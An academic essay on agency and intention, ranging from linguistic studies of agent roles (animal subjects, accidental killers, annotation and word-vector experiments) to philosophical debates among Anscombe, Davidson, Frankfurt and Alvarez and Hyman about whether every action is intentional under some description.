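Dowty's remark treats sentience as having borderline cases, as baldness does. Someone with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know how many hairs they have. Whether a dog is willing to drive sheep might instead have a definite answer that we don't know, like whether there is a coin in a closed fist. The "4 or 5" in the table is meant in this way, as a record of disagreement about the dog rather than a sign that the dog is partly willing.

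So Dowty's text best supports the view that animals have a lesser degree of sentience only. Volition presupposes sentience, but it need not also come in degrees, because a graded condition can have an all-or-nothing result. Temperature comes in degrees, for example, but a thermostat switches the heating either on or off. Similarly, animals above some level of awareness might be fully capable of willing involvement, and those below it not at all. It also seems natural to think that an animal only dimly aware of an event can be only dimly willing. Dowty's remark about sentience is compatible with both possibilities, so it doesn't establish whether a dog can intend anything.

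### Animals in the British National Corpus

If Dowty's remark leaves volition open, the way people write about animals may help. Kudrnáčová (2013), in *Agentivity type in animals*, collected examples from the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of written and spoken British English, mostly from the late twentieth century. She asked whether animals pass the standard tests for agents, and whether passing means the same for them as for people.

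Animals easily pass some tests for agency. "The horse galloped" is a good answer to "What did the horse do?" Sentences about animals can also take purpose clauses, as in the example of a horse that galloped to the stable to escape the rain.

Commands are much more restricted. People give them to trained animals such as dogs, and for a small range of actions such as fetching and lying down. Kudrnáčová believes that they work because the animal has learned to associate a certain stimulus with a certain reaction. In her corpus example, an owner complains that his dog ignores "sit" but sits straight away if he is holding a biscuit. This doesn't fit her explanation very well, because a dog that sits only when there is something to gain isn't reacting automatically to the word. It may be reacting automatically to the biscuit, or it may want the biscuit and know how to get it. Only an experiment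 could distinguish these two explanations.

Writers in the corpus describe tigers that "deliberately and consistently hunt human prey", a stallion deliberately herding his mares, an otter setting out purposefully for the shore, and a cat purposely making a nuisance of itself. But Kudrnáčová found no animal in the corpus described as acting "intentionally", "voluntarily", "unintentionally" or "involuntarily".

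She concludes that English treats animal agents differently from human ones. In her view, "deliberately" and "purposely" imply conscious forethought when the subject is human, but only draw attention to a goal when it is an animal. One of her examples supports this strongly. A writer says that some animals "purposely conserve energy" by sleeping, and surely nobody thinks that a dormouse consciously plans to save energy when it goes to sleep. The purpose here is biological, like a heart's when it beats faster to supply the muscles.

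In the tiger example, by contrast, the writer is distinguishing tigers that habitually hunt people from those that don't, and says that the former are extremely rare. This is also an ordinary use of "deliberately" for people, to separate what someone was aiming at from what merely happened. Another example is a warning that dog owners may wrongly suppose a dog to be "deliberately disobedient or simply stupid". Kudrnáčová takes this as a projection of the human world onto the dog, which expresses the speaker's feelings. That may be right, but the warning makes sense only if refusing a command is different from failing to follow it, and a trainer who confuses the two will train the dog badly.

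The missing adverbs are weaker evidence than they seem. "Intentionally" is rarer than "deliberately", so one would expect fewer examples with animals anyway. These adverbs also tend to occur in contexts that don't involve animals. British housing law classes some people as "intentionally homeless", and people resign from jobs or hand over documents "voluntarily". If writers avoided "intentionally" because they thought that animals have no intentions, they should have been willing to use "unintentionally". The absence of both words suggests that they were not drawing that contrast for animals at all. Finding out more would require comparing how often each adverb occurs with people and with animals in similar texts, such as accounts of hunting or fighting.

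Kudrnáčová reports William Croft's research on languages with classifiers, which are elements that sort things by kind. With verbs of motion, position and handling, classifiers on the verb distinguish living beings from lifeless things, but never humans from other animals. The Czech linguist Zdeněk Hlavsa, by contrast, put animals in a class with the machines and tools that people use, because one can travel by horse as well as by plane. Kudrnáčová accepts the comparison only for transport, since a horse can also gallop of its own accord. Where grammar places animals therefore depends on what speakers need to distinguish in a particular construction.

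### Should self-consciousness replace sentience?

Kudrnáčová also concludes that sentience, which is on Dowty's list, can't separate human from animal agents because animals have it too. She proposes replacing it with "self-consciousness" for the human world.

The proposal to replace sentience with self-consciousness has trouble with "see", because someone absorbed in watching a comet sees it without thinking of herself, and a baby sees its bottle long before it can think of itself as the one who sees. "See" would therefore not entail self-consciousness for its human subjects, and the Argument Selection Principle would stop working for this verb. With sentience on the list, "Mary saw the comet" gives Mary two agent properties, sentience and independent existence, and gives the comet only the latter, so Mary is the subject. Without sentience, each would have one, and English ought to allow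 a counterpart of "see" that takes the comet as its subject, just as "frighten" is a counterpart of "fear". English has "The comet was visible to Mary", but no such transitive verb.

Restricting the change to people makes the problem worse, because "see" would then entail one thing about Mary and another about her dog. "Mary and her dog saw the comet" would use the verb in two senses at once, yet the sentence isn't odd. The entailment comes from the verb, which is the same whoever the subject is.

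Adding self-consciousness to Dowty's list would be more sensible than replacing sentience with it. Some verbs seem to require self-consciousness, since to apologise, confess or boast, someone must regard herself as having done something. But these verbs already require a willing and sentient subject, which is enough to explain why the person who confesses is the subject. Dowty's list contains only properties that help to determine subjects and objects, and self-consciousness seems unnecessary for that purpose. Kudrnáčová reasonably wants a way to distinguish human agents from animal ones, but Dowty's list was not meant for that.

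Kudrnáčová's own examples also show that people often act without much self-awareness. One person instinctively jerks his hand off a pad, and another instinctively heads for the door to the garden. She replies that awareness is a matter of degree, with "instinctively" marking a low degree and "consciously" a high one, and that agentivity is therefore a scale. If so, a person who snatches her hand away and a dog that snatches a sausage might be close together on that scale. Self-consciousness would then separate some human actions from others at least as much as it separates humans from animals.

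### From adverbs to animal minds

Kudrnáčová moves easily between claims about how people speak about animals and claims about what animals are like. She says that animals are not consciously aware of the purposes of their movements, and that their purposeful movements are automatic reactions to stimuli. No corpus could establish this. She supports it mainly by citing philosophers, and then uses it to interpret the corpus. She says that "deliberately", when used of tigers, can't mean conscious forethought because animals have none, and she treats the absence of "intentionally" with animals as a sign that animal agency is different. It is hard to see what a writer could have said about a tiger that would have counted against her view.

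The philosophers she relies on disagree with each other, and their views don't match her findings about adverbs. Anthony Kenny held that animals do things voluntarily but don't act for reasons, because only a being that can give reasons can act for them. On his view, we should expect to find "voluntarily" used with animals, but it is among the adverbs she did not find. John Searle said that a dog chasing a ball round the garden is performing an intentional action, so on his account the dog has an intention even though it can't describe what it is doing.

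Evidence that seems to favour animals requires just as much care. Readers of "The dog killed the rabbit" may assume that the dog meant to, although "kill" doesn't entail it. The linguist Kerstin Blume distinguished between agent properties that a verb entails, presupposes, or only suggests in conversation. Muermann adopts this distinction in *DOM and Role Semantics in Romance* and supports it with tests. In the rabbit example, the dog's willingness is at most suggested.

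People get some of this impression even from grammar alone. Kako (2006), in *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects*, asked people to rate subjects and objects for the properties on Dowty's lists. They rated the subjects of real verbs as more like agents than the objects, as the theory predicts. They did the same when Kako replaced the content words with nonsense, as in "The rom mecked the zarg". They couldn't know whether a rom has a mind, but it seemed more like an agent than the zarg because it was the subject.

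In *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, 93 people rated five of Dowty's properties in 39 pairs of Italian sentences, in which an instrument was either the subject or part of a phrase like "with the key". Ratings for some properties depended on the instrument's position in the sentence, while ratings for others depended on the meaning of the words and on what people know about the world. If someone reads that a dog drove the sheep into the pen and pictures a determined animal, her impression may come as much from the word order and what she already knows about dogs as from anything this dog did.

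## Can a sentence have an agent that intends nothing?

A dog that only meant to play with a rabbit may still have killed it, since "kill" and "break", unlike "murder", don't require an intention. Linguists disagree about whether the subject of such a verb is an agent if the subject intends nothing.

### Where the intention in "murder" comes from

"On purpose" adds information in "John killed Tom on purpose" but sounds redundant in "John murdered Tom on purpose". Ausensi, Yu and Smith (2021), in *Agent entailments and the division of labor between functional structure and roots*, find the same redundancy with "assassinate" and "massacre", and with verbs of taking by force such as "confiscate", "seize" and "snatch". These verbs also resist "by accident", with one exception. If John waits in a dark office to shoot his boss, Tim, but shoots his friend Bill instead, Ausensi, Yu and Smith accept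 "John murdered Bill by accident". John must have intended to kill somebody, but not necessarily Bill.

The requirement of intention could come from the verb or from the agent role. In an influential 1996 theory, Angelika Kratzer proposed that the verb contributes only the event and the thing affected, and that a separate grammatical element, Voice, adds the agent. On this theory, "Mary fed the dog" describes an event e that meets two conditions, feed(the dog)(e) and agent(Mary)(e), and the requirement of intention belongs to the second.

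Ausensi and colleagues test this with "again", which requires an earlier event of the same kind. If Brendan kicks a ball and then Anne kicks it, you can say "Anne kicked it again", although she has only kicked it once. Here "again" applies only to "kick the ball", not to the kicker. Their examples with verbs of killing come from films and fairy tales, where victims can come back to life.

| First event | Second event | Sentence | Judgement |
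|---|---|---|---|
| A knight kills his king by accident | The knight kills the revived king on purpose | The knight killed the king again | good |
| The same | The same | The knight assassinated the king again | bad |
| Mike murders Bill | Freddy murders the revived Bill | Freddy murdered Bill again | bad |
| The FBI confiscates money and returns it | The police confiscate it | The police confiscated the money again | good |
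| Customs officers move bags out of the way, unaware of illegal goods inside | The FBI takes the bags from criminals | The FBI confiscated the bags again | bad |

The last two rows matter most. The police can confiscate "again" what the FBI confiscated before, so "again" can leave out the agent. If intention were part of the agent role, "again" would then leave out the intention as well, and the officers' moving the bags ought to count as an earlier event of the right kind. It doesn't, so Ausensi and colleagues place the intention in the verb. In slightly simplified form, their entries are:

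- murder: λx.λy.λe[causer(e) = y ∧ murder(e) ∧ theme(e) = x]
- snatch: λx.λe[snatch(e) ∧ theme(e) = x]

Each λ marks a slot for the rest of the sentence to fill, where x is the victim or the thing taken, y is the killer, and e is the event. In addition, murder(e) requires that whoever causes the event intends a death, and snatch(e) similarly requires an intention to get hold of something. But only "murder" has a slot for the one who does it. "Again" can attach only when the event slot alone is still open, which is after the killer has been added to "murder" but before the thief has been added to "snatch."

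The evidence about taking is weaker than the evidence about killing. The knight's sword goes into the king's chest both times, so the two killings differ mainly in intention. The customs officers, however, moved the bags on purpose and didn't take them from anyone by force. In the "snatch" example, Mary's first taking of John's watch is also on purpose, because he has asked her to get it repaired. "Again" may sound wrong simply because nobody confiscated or snatched anything the first time. A better example would need a first taking that was just as forcible but unintended, and it is hard to think of one.

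The judgements also come from two of the authors, and two reviewers who speak American English accepted sentences like "Freddy murdered Bill again" when someone else had murdered Bill the first time. This disagreement weakens the argument less than one might expect. If the reviewers would still reject "murdered again" when the first killing was an accident, then their "murder" works as "confiscate" is supposed to, with a meaning that includes the intention but not the agent.

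### Accidental agents, stones and storms

If the intention in "murder" comes from the verb, the agent role might require none, though not everyone accepts this. Raffaella Folli and Heidi Harley noticed that "The sea ate the beach" is bad but "The sea ate the beach away" is fine. They explained the difference with two elements of verb meaning. One means "do" and requires an agent capable of intentional action, while the other means "cause" and allows anything that can start a change. On this view, the sea in the second sentence is a causer, not an agent.

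Martin, Schäfer and Pinon (2024), in *Transitives with inchoative semantics*, also separate agents from causers, but they draw the line between individuals and events. An agent is an individual that takes part in the event, while a causer is an event or fact that brings it about, such as an explosion, a fall, or the fact that nobody watered the plants. They count a stone, the sea and a sleepwalker as agents, writing that "Reduced agents are still agents".

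Dates provide some support for this view. Suppose Fred accidentally shoots his dog on 23 December and it dies on the 25th. Kanazawa, in *Simplex Causatives and Sub-lexical Scope*, quotes Martin's observation that the gunshot can have "eventually killed" the dog on the 25th, but it is odd to say that Fred "eventually killed" it that day. The gunshot is an earlier event that leads to the dying, while Fred's act is part of the killing itself. Fred therefore differs from the gunshot as a subject of "kill", even though he didn't intend to kill the dog.

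Intention matters to how people talk about such cases. In Kanazawa's pilot, 11 English speakers more readily accepted separate dates and places for a person's act if the person had intended the result. Kanazawa also reports an experiment by Phillip Wolff, in which people used simple verbs like "break" more willingly when a girl threw a ball at a vase than when she lost control of the ball and it bounced into the vase. But a description can be true even when people are less willing to use it, and a girl who says "I broke the vase" after losing control of the ball is telling the truth.

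Some linguists have proposed that the subject in such a sentence stands for an event, so that "Nina broke the vase" means that something Nina did broke it. Martin and colleagues reply that this works with verbs like "surprise" but not with "break". A long-dead ancestor can surprise someone this morning, perhaps through an old letter, but she can't break a window. The subject of "break" has to stand for the person herself, even when she acts by accident.

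Their agent role has a weak meaning and a strong one. In the weak sense an agent merely brings something about. The strong sense adds control:

in-control agent(e, x) ↔ agent(e, x) ∧ control(e, x)

Hearers assume the strong sense when the subject is a person or an animal, unless something counts against it. In an example from Robert Truswell, a picnic is ending and nothing has touched the leftovers yet. If Tom is walking towards them with petrol, matches and a look of steely intent, a friend can already say "Tom's destroying what's left of the food". She can't say so yet if Tom is drunk and his dancing is bringing him closer to the food. She also can't say that the sea is destroying the food as the tide comes in. Once Tom has danced all over the food, though, "Tom destroyed what's left of the food" is true even if he did it by accident.

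The word "almost" produces a similar grouping. If Chiara meant to break a vase and almost did, she may have only been about to act. But if Gianni almost broke one inadvertently, he had probably already stumbled, and if a ladder almost broke one, it had probably already tipped. Phrases like "in ten minutes" also group the cases this way. A skilled mosquito-hunter can kill a mosquito in ten minutes, counting from the start of the hunt, but a sleepwalker who wanders about for ten minutes and then treads on one hasn't killed it in ten minutes. In all these respects, people who aren't in control are more like ladders and seas than like people who are.

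Control also affects whether a speaker can deny the result. Martin (2020), in *(Non)-agentive uses of causative predicates*, repeats an old observation that a speaker can say Ivan taught someone the basics of Russian although she still knows nothing, but can't say the same of a textbook. Demirdache and Martin, in *Agent control over non culminating events*, review evidence for this connection between control and deniable results from Romance, Germanic and Salish languages and from Mandarin.

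However, "control" is probably the wrong word for what the picnic sentences show. Martin and colleagues find that an alarm clock works like Tom with his matches in these sentences. It can be "waking Ana up" when it has rung three times and she hasn't stirred, but the noise of a dishwasher can't. The clock intends nothing and can't decide to stop, but it has a function, so anyone who hears it ring knows what the ringing is for. Tom's petrol and matches also let an observer tell what result he is aiming at. The sentences therefore seem to depend on whether an observer can recognise the result an activity is aimed at before it happens. Someone who sees a dog scratching at a closed door and says "The dog's opening the door" is treating the scratching as aimed at a result, but she would treat the clock's ringing the same way.

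One reviewer found the sentences about Ana and the picnic doubtful without the word "trying", and speakers may well differ on them. Martin and colleagues leave an experiment for future research. Their broad agent role also rests partly on a definition. They allow only agents and causers as subjects of these verbs, and causers are events, so a stone has to be an agent. The pair about Fred and the gunshot is still good evidence that accidental agents are agents, but the case for the stone is less direct.

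### Hitting the ball and hitting the crossbar

Often the verb doesn't show whether the subject acted intentionally, but the rest of the sentence does. In "The player hit the ball", most people take the player to have meant to hit it. In "The midfielder hit the crossbar", they assume he was aiming at the goal and hit the crossbar by accident. Ježek (2025), in *Lexical vs. compositional Agency*, uses this pair, translated from Italian, to argue that the object can determine whether the subject is an agent.

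She divides verbs into three classes. "Repair", "polish" and "murder" select an agent as subject, "die" and "fall" select a non-agent, and "hit", "kill" and "sink" are unmarked. Context can override what verbs in the first two classes select, which she calls coercion. Her examples come from an Italian web corpus of more than 12 billion words. Installing a program is normally deliberate, but a computer user can inadvertently install a virus. A wrestler, like the stuntman on the film set, can fall deliberately.

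Ježek's own definition of an agent is strict. The subject must be animate and sentient, act voluntarily, control the action, and have a goal. By this definition the midfielder who hits the crossbar isn't an agent, but Martin and colleagues count him as one. They can still agree that he kicked the ball on purpose and that it went where he didn't want it to go.

The different readings also seem to come from knowledge of football more than from grammar, a possibility Ježek raises. In a contest to hit the crossbar from the halfway line, the same sentence would describe a success. She also classes "score" with verbs that don't select an agent, because the result isn't under the player's control. This is less convincing, since a striker who scores three goals has usually tried to.

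In another of Ježek's examples, a child drinks detergent, mistaking it for water. She concludes that the object turns the child into an involuntary participant. The linguist Seppo Kittilä, whom she quotes, thinks that drinking is always voluntary and that only the target is wrong. Kittilä's description is better because it distinguishes this child from one who is forced to swallow the detergent.

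### Asking people about volition, awareness and causation

All these judgements come from linguists thinking about sentences, many of them invented. Reisinger and colleagues instead turned Dowty's entailments into questions that people without training could answer. For a given verb and participant, they asked how likely it was that the participant caused the event, chose to be involved, was aware of being involved, was sentient, and so on. Answers ran from 1, "very unlikely", to 5, "very likely".

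The first experiment repeated Kako's test of real verbs with made-up nouns, using 16 people recruited online. They too rated subjects as more agent-like than objects were. The second experiment used real sentences, mostly from the *Wall Street Journal*, and covered more than 9,000 participants in the events described by nearly 5,000 verb occurrences. A single annotator did all the annotation for it, which took close to 350 hours.

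The researchers had chosen this annotator for agreeing with others in a pilot. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. This annotator's average kappa with the five other most active annotators was 0.576. Later, four researchers answered 209 of the questions, and their values ranged from 0.479 to 0.642, with the lowest for someone who spoke English as a second language. This is moderate to fairly good agreement, but the large data set still records one person's reading of the news.

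Causation turned out to be the strongest predictor of which participant was the subject. The properties came apart most clearly in three sentences with "kill":

| Subject of "kill" | Caused it | Chose to be involved | Aware | Sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assassin who killed a judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| An untrained woman who killed a client in a botched job | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| An antibody that killed a cell | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

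VerbNet, an older annotation scheme, labels all three subjects "agent", although its definition of an agent includes acting "intentionally or consciously". The antibody doesn't meet that definition, so its label must have come from the verb.

Such cases are not typical of subjects labelled as agents. Participants with that label in VerbNet had average ratings of 4.9 for causation, 4.8 for volition and 4.9 for awareness, excluding answers where the question made no sense. For recipients, such as someone who is given a book, the averages were 1.4, 3.6 and 4.8. The three properties usually occur together in agents, which helps to explain why people expect an agent to have intentions, but they can also occur separately. In all, the annotator's answers formed about 800 different combinations.

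The ratings show what a reader finds likely, which may not be literally true. The annotator consistently rated companies as capable of awareness. When Mazda made a car for Ford, the annotator gave Ford a 5 for being aware of its involvement. Few people would conclude that Ford has a mind in addition to those of its staff.

### Verbs like "snore" and "sneeze"

Verbs without an object offer a different kind of evidence, because English grammar divides them into two classes. One can say "the frozen lake" but not "the played child". Linguists call verbs like "freeze" *unaccusative* and verbs like "play" *unergative*. A common explanation is that unergative verbs describe what an agent does, while unaccusative verbs are *telic*, meaning they describe events with a natural endpoint. But when people rated verbs for both properties in an earlier study, their ratings predicted the grammar poorly.

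In *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) measured agentivity another way, using word vectors. Each word's vector is a list of 300 numbers that a program computes from the words that appear near it in a large collection of texts. To make a scale of agentivity, they chose "seed" words for each end, subtracted the vectors at one end from those at the other, and averaged the differences. If f is the resulting direction and w is a verb's vector, the verb's score is (w · f) / ‖f‖. They made a scale of telicity in the same way, then compared the scores with people's ratings of how acceptable 138 verbs are in phrases like "the frozen lake".

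As the common explanation predicts, such phrases were less acceptable with more agentive verbs and more acceptable with more telic ones. The agentivity and telicity scales also predicted the grammar much better than the earlier ratings had. On a measure of how well a model predicts answers it wasn't fitted to, the agentivity scale alone improved the score by 466.5, compared with 147.4 for people's ratings of how actively or intentionally something is done.

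The seed words for the agentive end of the scale included "think", "you", "he" and "she". Neu and colleagues left out "deliberate", "intentional" and "volition" because they did not improve the fit. "Snore" and "sneeze" score fairly high on the scale, although people rate them very low for intention. Their scores are consistent with English grammar, since "the sneezed child" is as unacceptable as "the played child".

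This comparison is somewhat circular, because Neu and colleagues picked the seed words that best fitted the grammatical data and then measured how well the scale fitted those data. They avoided most of this problem in a further test by building other scales from people's ratings of 1,200 nouns, without using the grammatical data. A scale for how likely a thing is to move brought an improvement of 444.6, while one for having goals brought only 74.3. They conclude that this part of English grammar is more sensitive to physical signs of life, such as movement, than to volition and purpose. But the scores are averages over all uses of a verb, so they can't show whether a particular sneeze was faked.

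### Bullets, cranes and beavers

The agent role therefore doesn't require intention, at least on any definition that counts Fred as the agent when he shoots his dog by accident. Someone who prefers Ježek's definition can deny this, but will need another name for Fred's role, which will behave much like the agent role.

This result doesn't extend from roles to the things that fill them. Grimm, in *The Bounds of Subjecthood*, observes that a crane can move dirt but a shovel can't, although a worker can move dirt with either. He attributes this to the crane's having power of its own. A bullet in flight has a kind of power too, so it can kill a president. But such power doesn't enable a bullet or a crane to act in the sense that the crane's driver can.

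In Grimm's model, animals can be sentient and start events, but only humans have volition. He assumes this rather than deriving it from sentences about animals. Ježek, discussing "The beaver cut down the tree to build a dam", reports growing support in the natural and social sciences for the view that animals act intentionally. If that view is right, she says, the sentence needs no coercion. On Grimm's assumption, the sentence would have to mean something weaker about a beaver than it would about a carpenter. It is good English on either view, so only a study of beavers could decide between them.

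## Must every action be intentional under some description?

When Fred accidentally shot and killed his dog, he may well have meant to do something else, such as pull the trigger of a gun he thought was empty. Many philosophers believe the killing was Fred's action only because he did something of this kind on purpose. This is the standard conception of action, which goes back to Anscombe and Davidson. If it is right, agents in the capacity sense need intention, though role agents don't, and a dog that can't intend anything can't act.

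### The man at the pump and the spilled coffee

The shepherd whose shout woke a baby may not have known that she was waking anyone. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a similar example of a man pumping water into a house. His arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, his shadow moves on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. He is surely not doing all of this on purpose.

Anscombe proposed that we find out what a man at a pump is doing intentionally by asking him "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. "Why are you pumping?" has an answer, such as "To fill the tank". But if asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he may say that he didn't know he was. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the question then doesn't apply, so he isn't beating out the rhythm intentionally, although he is pumping intentionally.

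Someone who answers "For no particular reason," by contrast, accepts the question. *Human action* (Aucouturier, 2022) quotes Anscombe's view that there would be no concept of intentional action if people never had reasons to give, although they may have none on a particular occasion. Anscombe therefore didn't require an agent to have a goal for every intentional action, let alone to think beforehand.

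Anscombe also tried not to rely on the word "involuntary", since it assumes the distinction she wanted to explain. Instead she used the fact that people know about some of their movements without observing them. Someone whose leg jerks as she falls asleep can feel that it jerked without looking, but she can't know in the same way what made it jerk. Anscombe could therefore classify the jerk as involuntary without first having a theory of the will.

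Davidson's essay "Agency" came out in 1971 and is now part of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He asked what distinguishes a person's deeds from things that merely happen to him, and he didn't expect grammar to settle it. "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, and "He coughed" leaves open whether coughing was something he did. Davidson then compared three ways in which he might spill his coffee:

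- He means to spill the coffee, and does.
- He means to spill what is in his cup, thinking that it is tea, but it is coffee.
- Someone jogs his hand, and the coffee spills.

Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did can be described in a way that makes it true that he did it intentionally. Suppose Davidson intentionally empties his cup, mistaking the coffee in it for tea. He doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but the spilling is still his action because it is the same event as emptying the cup. If he spills the coffee because someone jogs his hand, "I spilled the coffee" is still true, but the spilling isn't his action because nothing he does intentionally is the same event as the spilling.

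Whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described, but whether it is an action at all does not. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he doesn't intentionally kill Polonius, although Polonius is the man behind the curtain. The killing is Hamlet's action under either description. Davidson therefore thought that actions form a definite class of events but intentional actions do not, since the same event would have to be both in the class and outside it.

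By Davidson's criterion, a miscalculation is something a person does, because she is calculating on purpose. Such mistakes look like counterexamples because nobody can miscalculate on purpose, since someone who deliberately writes down a wrong answer has not miscalculated.

None of this involves forethought. In a later essay, Davidson described a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. The cook need not reason about it, but he must want to improve the taste and believe that sage will do so. From these attitudes he *could* have reasoned that adding sage was a good idea, if he had been aware of them and had time. This requires much less than deliberation, but it is still demanding for a dog, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes.

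Davidson was less strict than Anscombe about what agents must know. A man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes may be making them intentionally without knowing whether all ten are coming out. But Davidson thought the man must know what he is doing under some description, such as "trying to make ten copies".

### Beliefs and desires that work in the wrong way

The standard conception explains action in terms of intention, but it doesn't explain what makes something intentional. Davidson addressed that question with a separate causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory. According to this theory, an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The cook adds sage intentionally because his desire for a tastier stew and his belief about sage cause him to add it. Other philosophers accept the standard conception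 but deny that reasons are causes. They think that giving someone's reason makes sense of what she did by revealing her goal, without identifying what caused the action.

Davidson required an agent's belief and desire to cause the action because they can make it look reasonable without having produced it. The cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, but put the sage in because someone jogged his arm.

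But even this isn't enough, as Davidson showed with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't loosen his hold intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

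In another example, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The causal chain goes astray outside the killer's body. David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned they would take, which would exclude the pigs. Davidson doubted that anything similar would work for the climber, whose chain goes astray inside him. Adding that the climber must also want to loosen his hold at that moment doesn't help, because this desire might unnerve him too. Adding an intention doesn't help either, because a man who has decided to let go in a minute may be so shaken by his decision that his hands open at once.

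Davidson concluded that he could not say what "the right way" is without already using the idea of acting intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deviant chains as the most serious problem for the causal theory. However, they are not a problem for the standard conception. If the loosening of the climber's hold was not intentional under any description, the conception implies that he didn't act, which seems correct. He lacked control over his hands, and some philosophers have therefore asked whether control could explain action without intention.

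### Frankfurt's spider and a man's beard

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it could, because creatures far simpler than people also control their movements. When a spider walks across a table, it directs its own legs. If a child pulls the legs along with threads, they may move in much the same way, but the spider isn't walking. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, breaks the argument into steps:

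1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast is the same in the lives of humans.
3. Spiders neither have intentions nor deliberate about what to do.
4. So intention can't explain the contrast for spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention can't explain it for humans either (from 2 and 4).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions the third premise, asking whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions and directing readers to research on spider cognition. The second premise is at least as doubtful. A spider and a person both guide their own legs when they walk, but something more might be going on in the person, and that might be what makes the walk her action.

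Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that intention isn't what distinguishes actions from happenings in general, not that people ever act without intention. Every human action could still be intentional under some description, as Davidson's criterion requires, even if human actions have something more basic in common with a spider's. Similarly, every car in a car park may have a number plate, although having one isn't what makes something a car. To refute the criterion, one needs a human action that isn't intentional under any description.

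An idle movement seems to be the best candidate for an action that is not intentional under any description. Suppose a man strokes his beard while he reads the newspaper. He isn't doing it for any purpose, and his mind is on the news. On Davidson's criterion, either the stroking is intentional under some description, or it is not his action, just as spilling his coffee is not his action when someone jogs his hand. The second option is hard to accept, since nobody and nothing else moved his hand, and he could have kept it still if asked.

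Frankfurt's approach handles the beard better. If the man's hand slips off his chin, he brings it back without thinking, much as a spider adjusts its legs to step over a crumb. Frankfurt described such behaviour as "purposive", and even something as pointless as stroking a beard may fit that description. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, observes that behaviour can be purposeful without anyone having a purpose in mind, as when people whistle a tune while they work. Whistling a tune has a structure, so a sneeze in the middle interrupts it and the next note continues it. Stroking a beard has less structure, but perhaps enough to count as purposive.

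Anscombe discussed this example, and her answer is surprising because philosophers regard her as a founder of the standard conception. In *Intention* she called casual movements "voluntary rather than intentional" if the person can explain them only by saying something like "I was fiddling". In a later paper, which Aucouturier quotes, she described idly stroking one's beard as the "act of a human being" but not a "human act". Human acts, in this sense, are under the command of reason. Some are not intentional, such as carelessly sleeping through the time when one ought to be doing something. Nothing that animals or babies do counts as a human act, even what an animal does intentionally.

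Aucouturier concludes that Anscombe, unlike Davidson, didn't hold that every human action is intentional under some description. The passages support this reading, so the strict version of the standard conception is Davidson's. But Anscombe's distinction doesn't help show that the man is passive when he strokes his beard. She counted the stroking as voluntary, and denied only that it was the sort of action that interests moral philosophers.

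### Actions without any intention

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, drop the requirement of intention altogether. For them, acting is using a power to make something happen, and an agent is whatever uses such a power. A man acts when he strokes his beard because he makes his hand move, and a volume of acid acts when it dissolves a lump of zinc.

Earlier philosophers who treated agents as causes usually said that an agent causes her own actions. Alvarez and Hyman reject this because it leads to a regress. If causing an action is itself an action, the agent has to cause that one as well, and so on. On their account, someone who raises her arm causes her arm to rise. The arm's rising is the result of her action, not the action itself, which avoids the regress.

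Richard Taylor argued that acid can't be an agent, since it is never up to the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the acid has the power to dissolve zinc even though it can't choose whether to use it. People can choose, and can do so for reasons, which makes intentional agency a special kind of agency. Alvarez and Hyman deny that calling the acid an agent treats it as a person with aims, because they attribute to it only the power to dissolve zinc.

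Alvarez and Hyman also maintain that some human actions are unintentional however one describes them. Part of their disagreement with Davidson about this is over how to count actions. In his example, a queen moves her hand, pours poison into the king's ear and so kills him. Davidson held that she performed a single action, and that its later effects only give us new ways to describe it. He wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Alvarez and Hyman hold that actions with different results are different actions. The movement of the queen's hand is one event and the king's death is another, so moving her hand and killing him were two actions.

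Suppose Jessica pulls a lever without knowing that it opens a trap. Davidson would count one action, which is intentional under the description "pulling the lever". Alvarez and Hyman would count opening the trap as a separate action, which would not be intentional. The standard conception can accommodate this case because it allows for unintentional actions that derive from intentional ones, and Jessica opened the trap by intentionally pulling the lever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one version of the conception even treats the derivative action as separate from the intentional one. For a serious objection, critics would need an action that doesn't derive from any intentional action.

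Hyman later listed several actions that may not be intentional under any description, quoted in *On Action and Integration* (Bianchi, 2025). They include ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's posture to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep, and laughing or crying out. Talking in one's sleep is a particularly hard case for Davidson, since the sleeper isn't trying to do anything and doesn't know that she is talking.

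But if making something happen is enough for action, it is hard to explain why the man strokes his beard but doesn't beat his heart. Both movements take place in his body, and something in his body produces them. Bianchi points out that Frankfurt had treated two contrasts as one. The first is between acting and being acted on, as when a drop of acid burns someone's skin. The second is between what a whole person does and what her parts do, as when her bone marrow makes blood cells. Nothing outside her is acting on her in that case, but she isn't the one making the cells.

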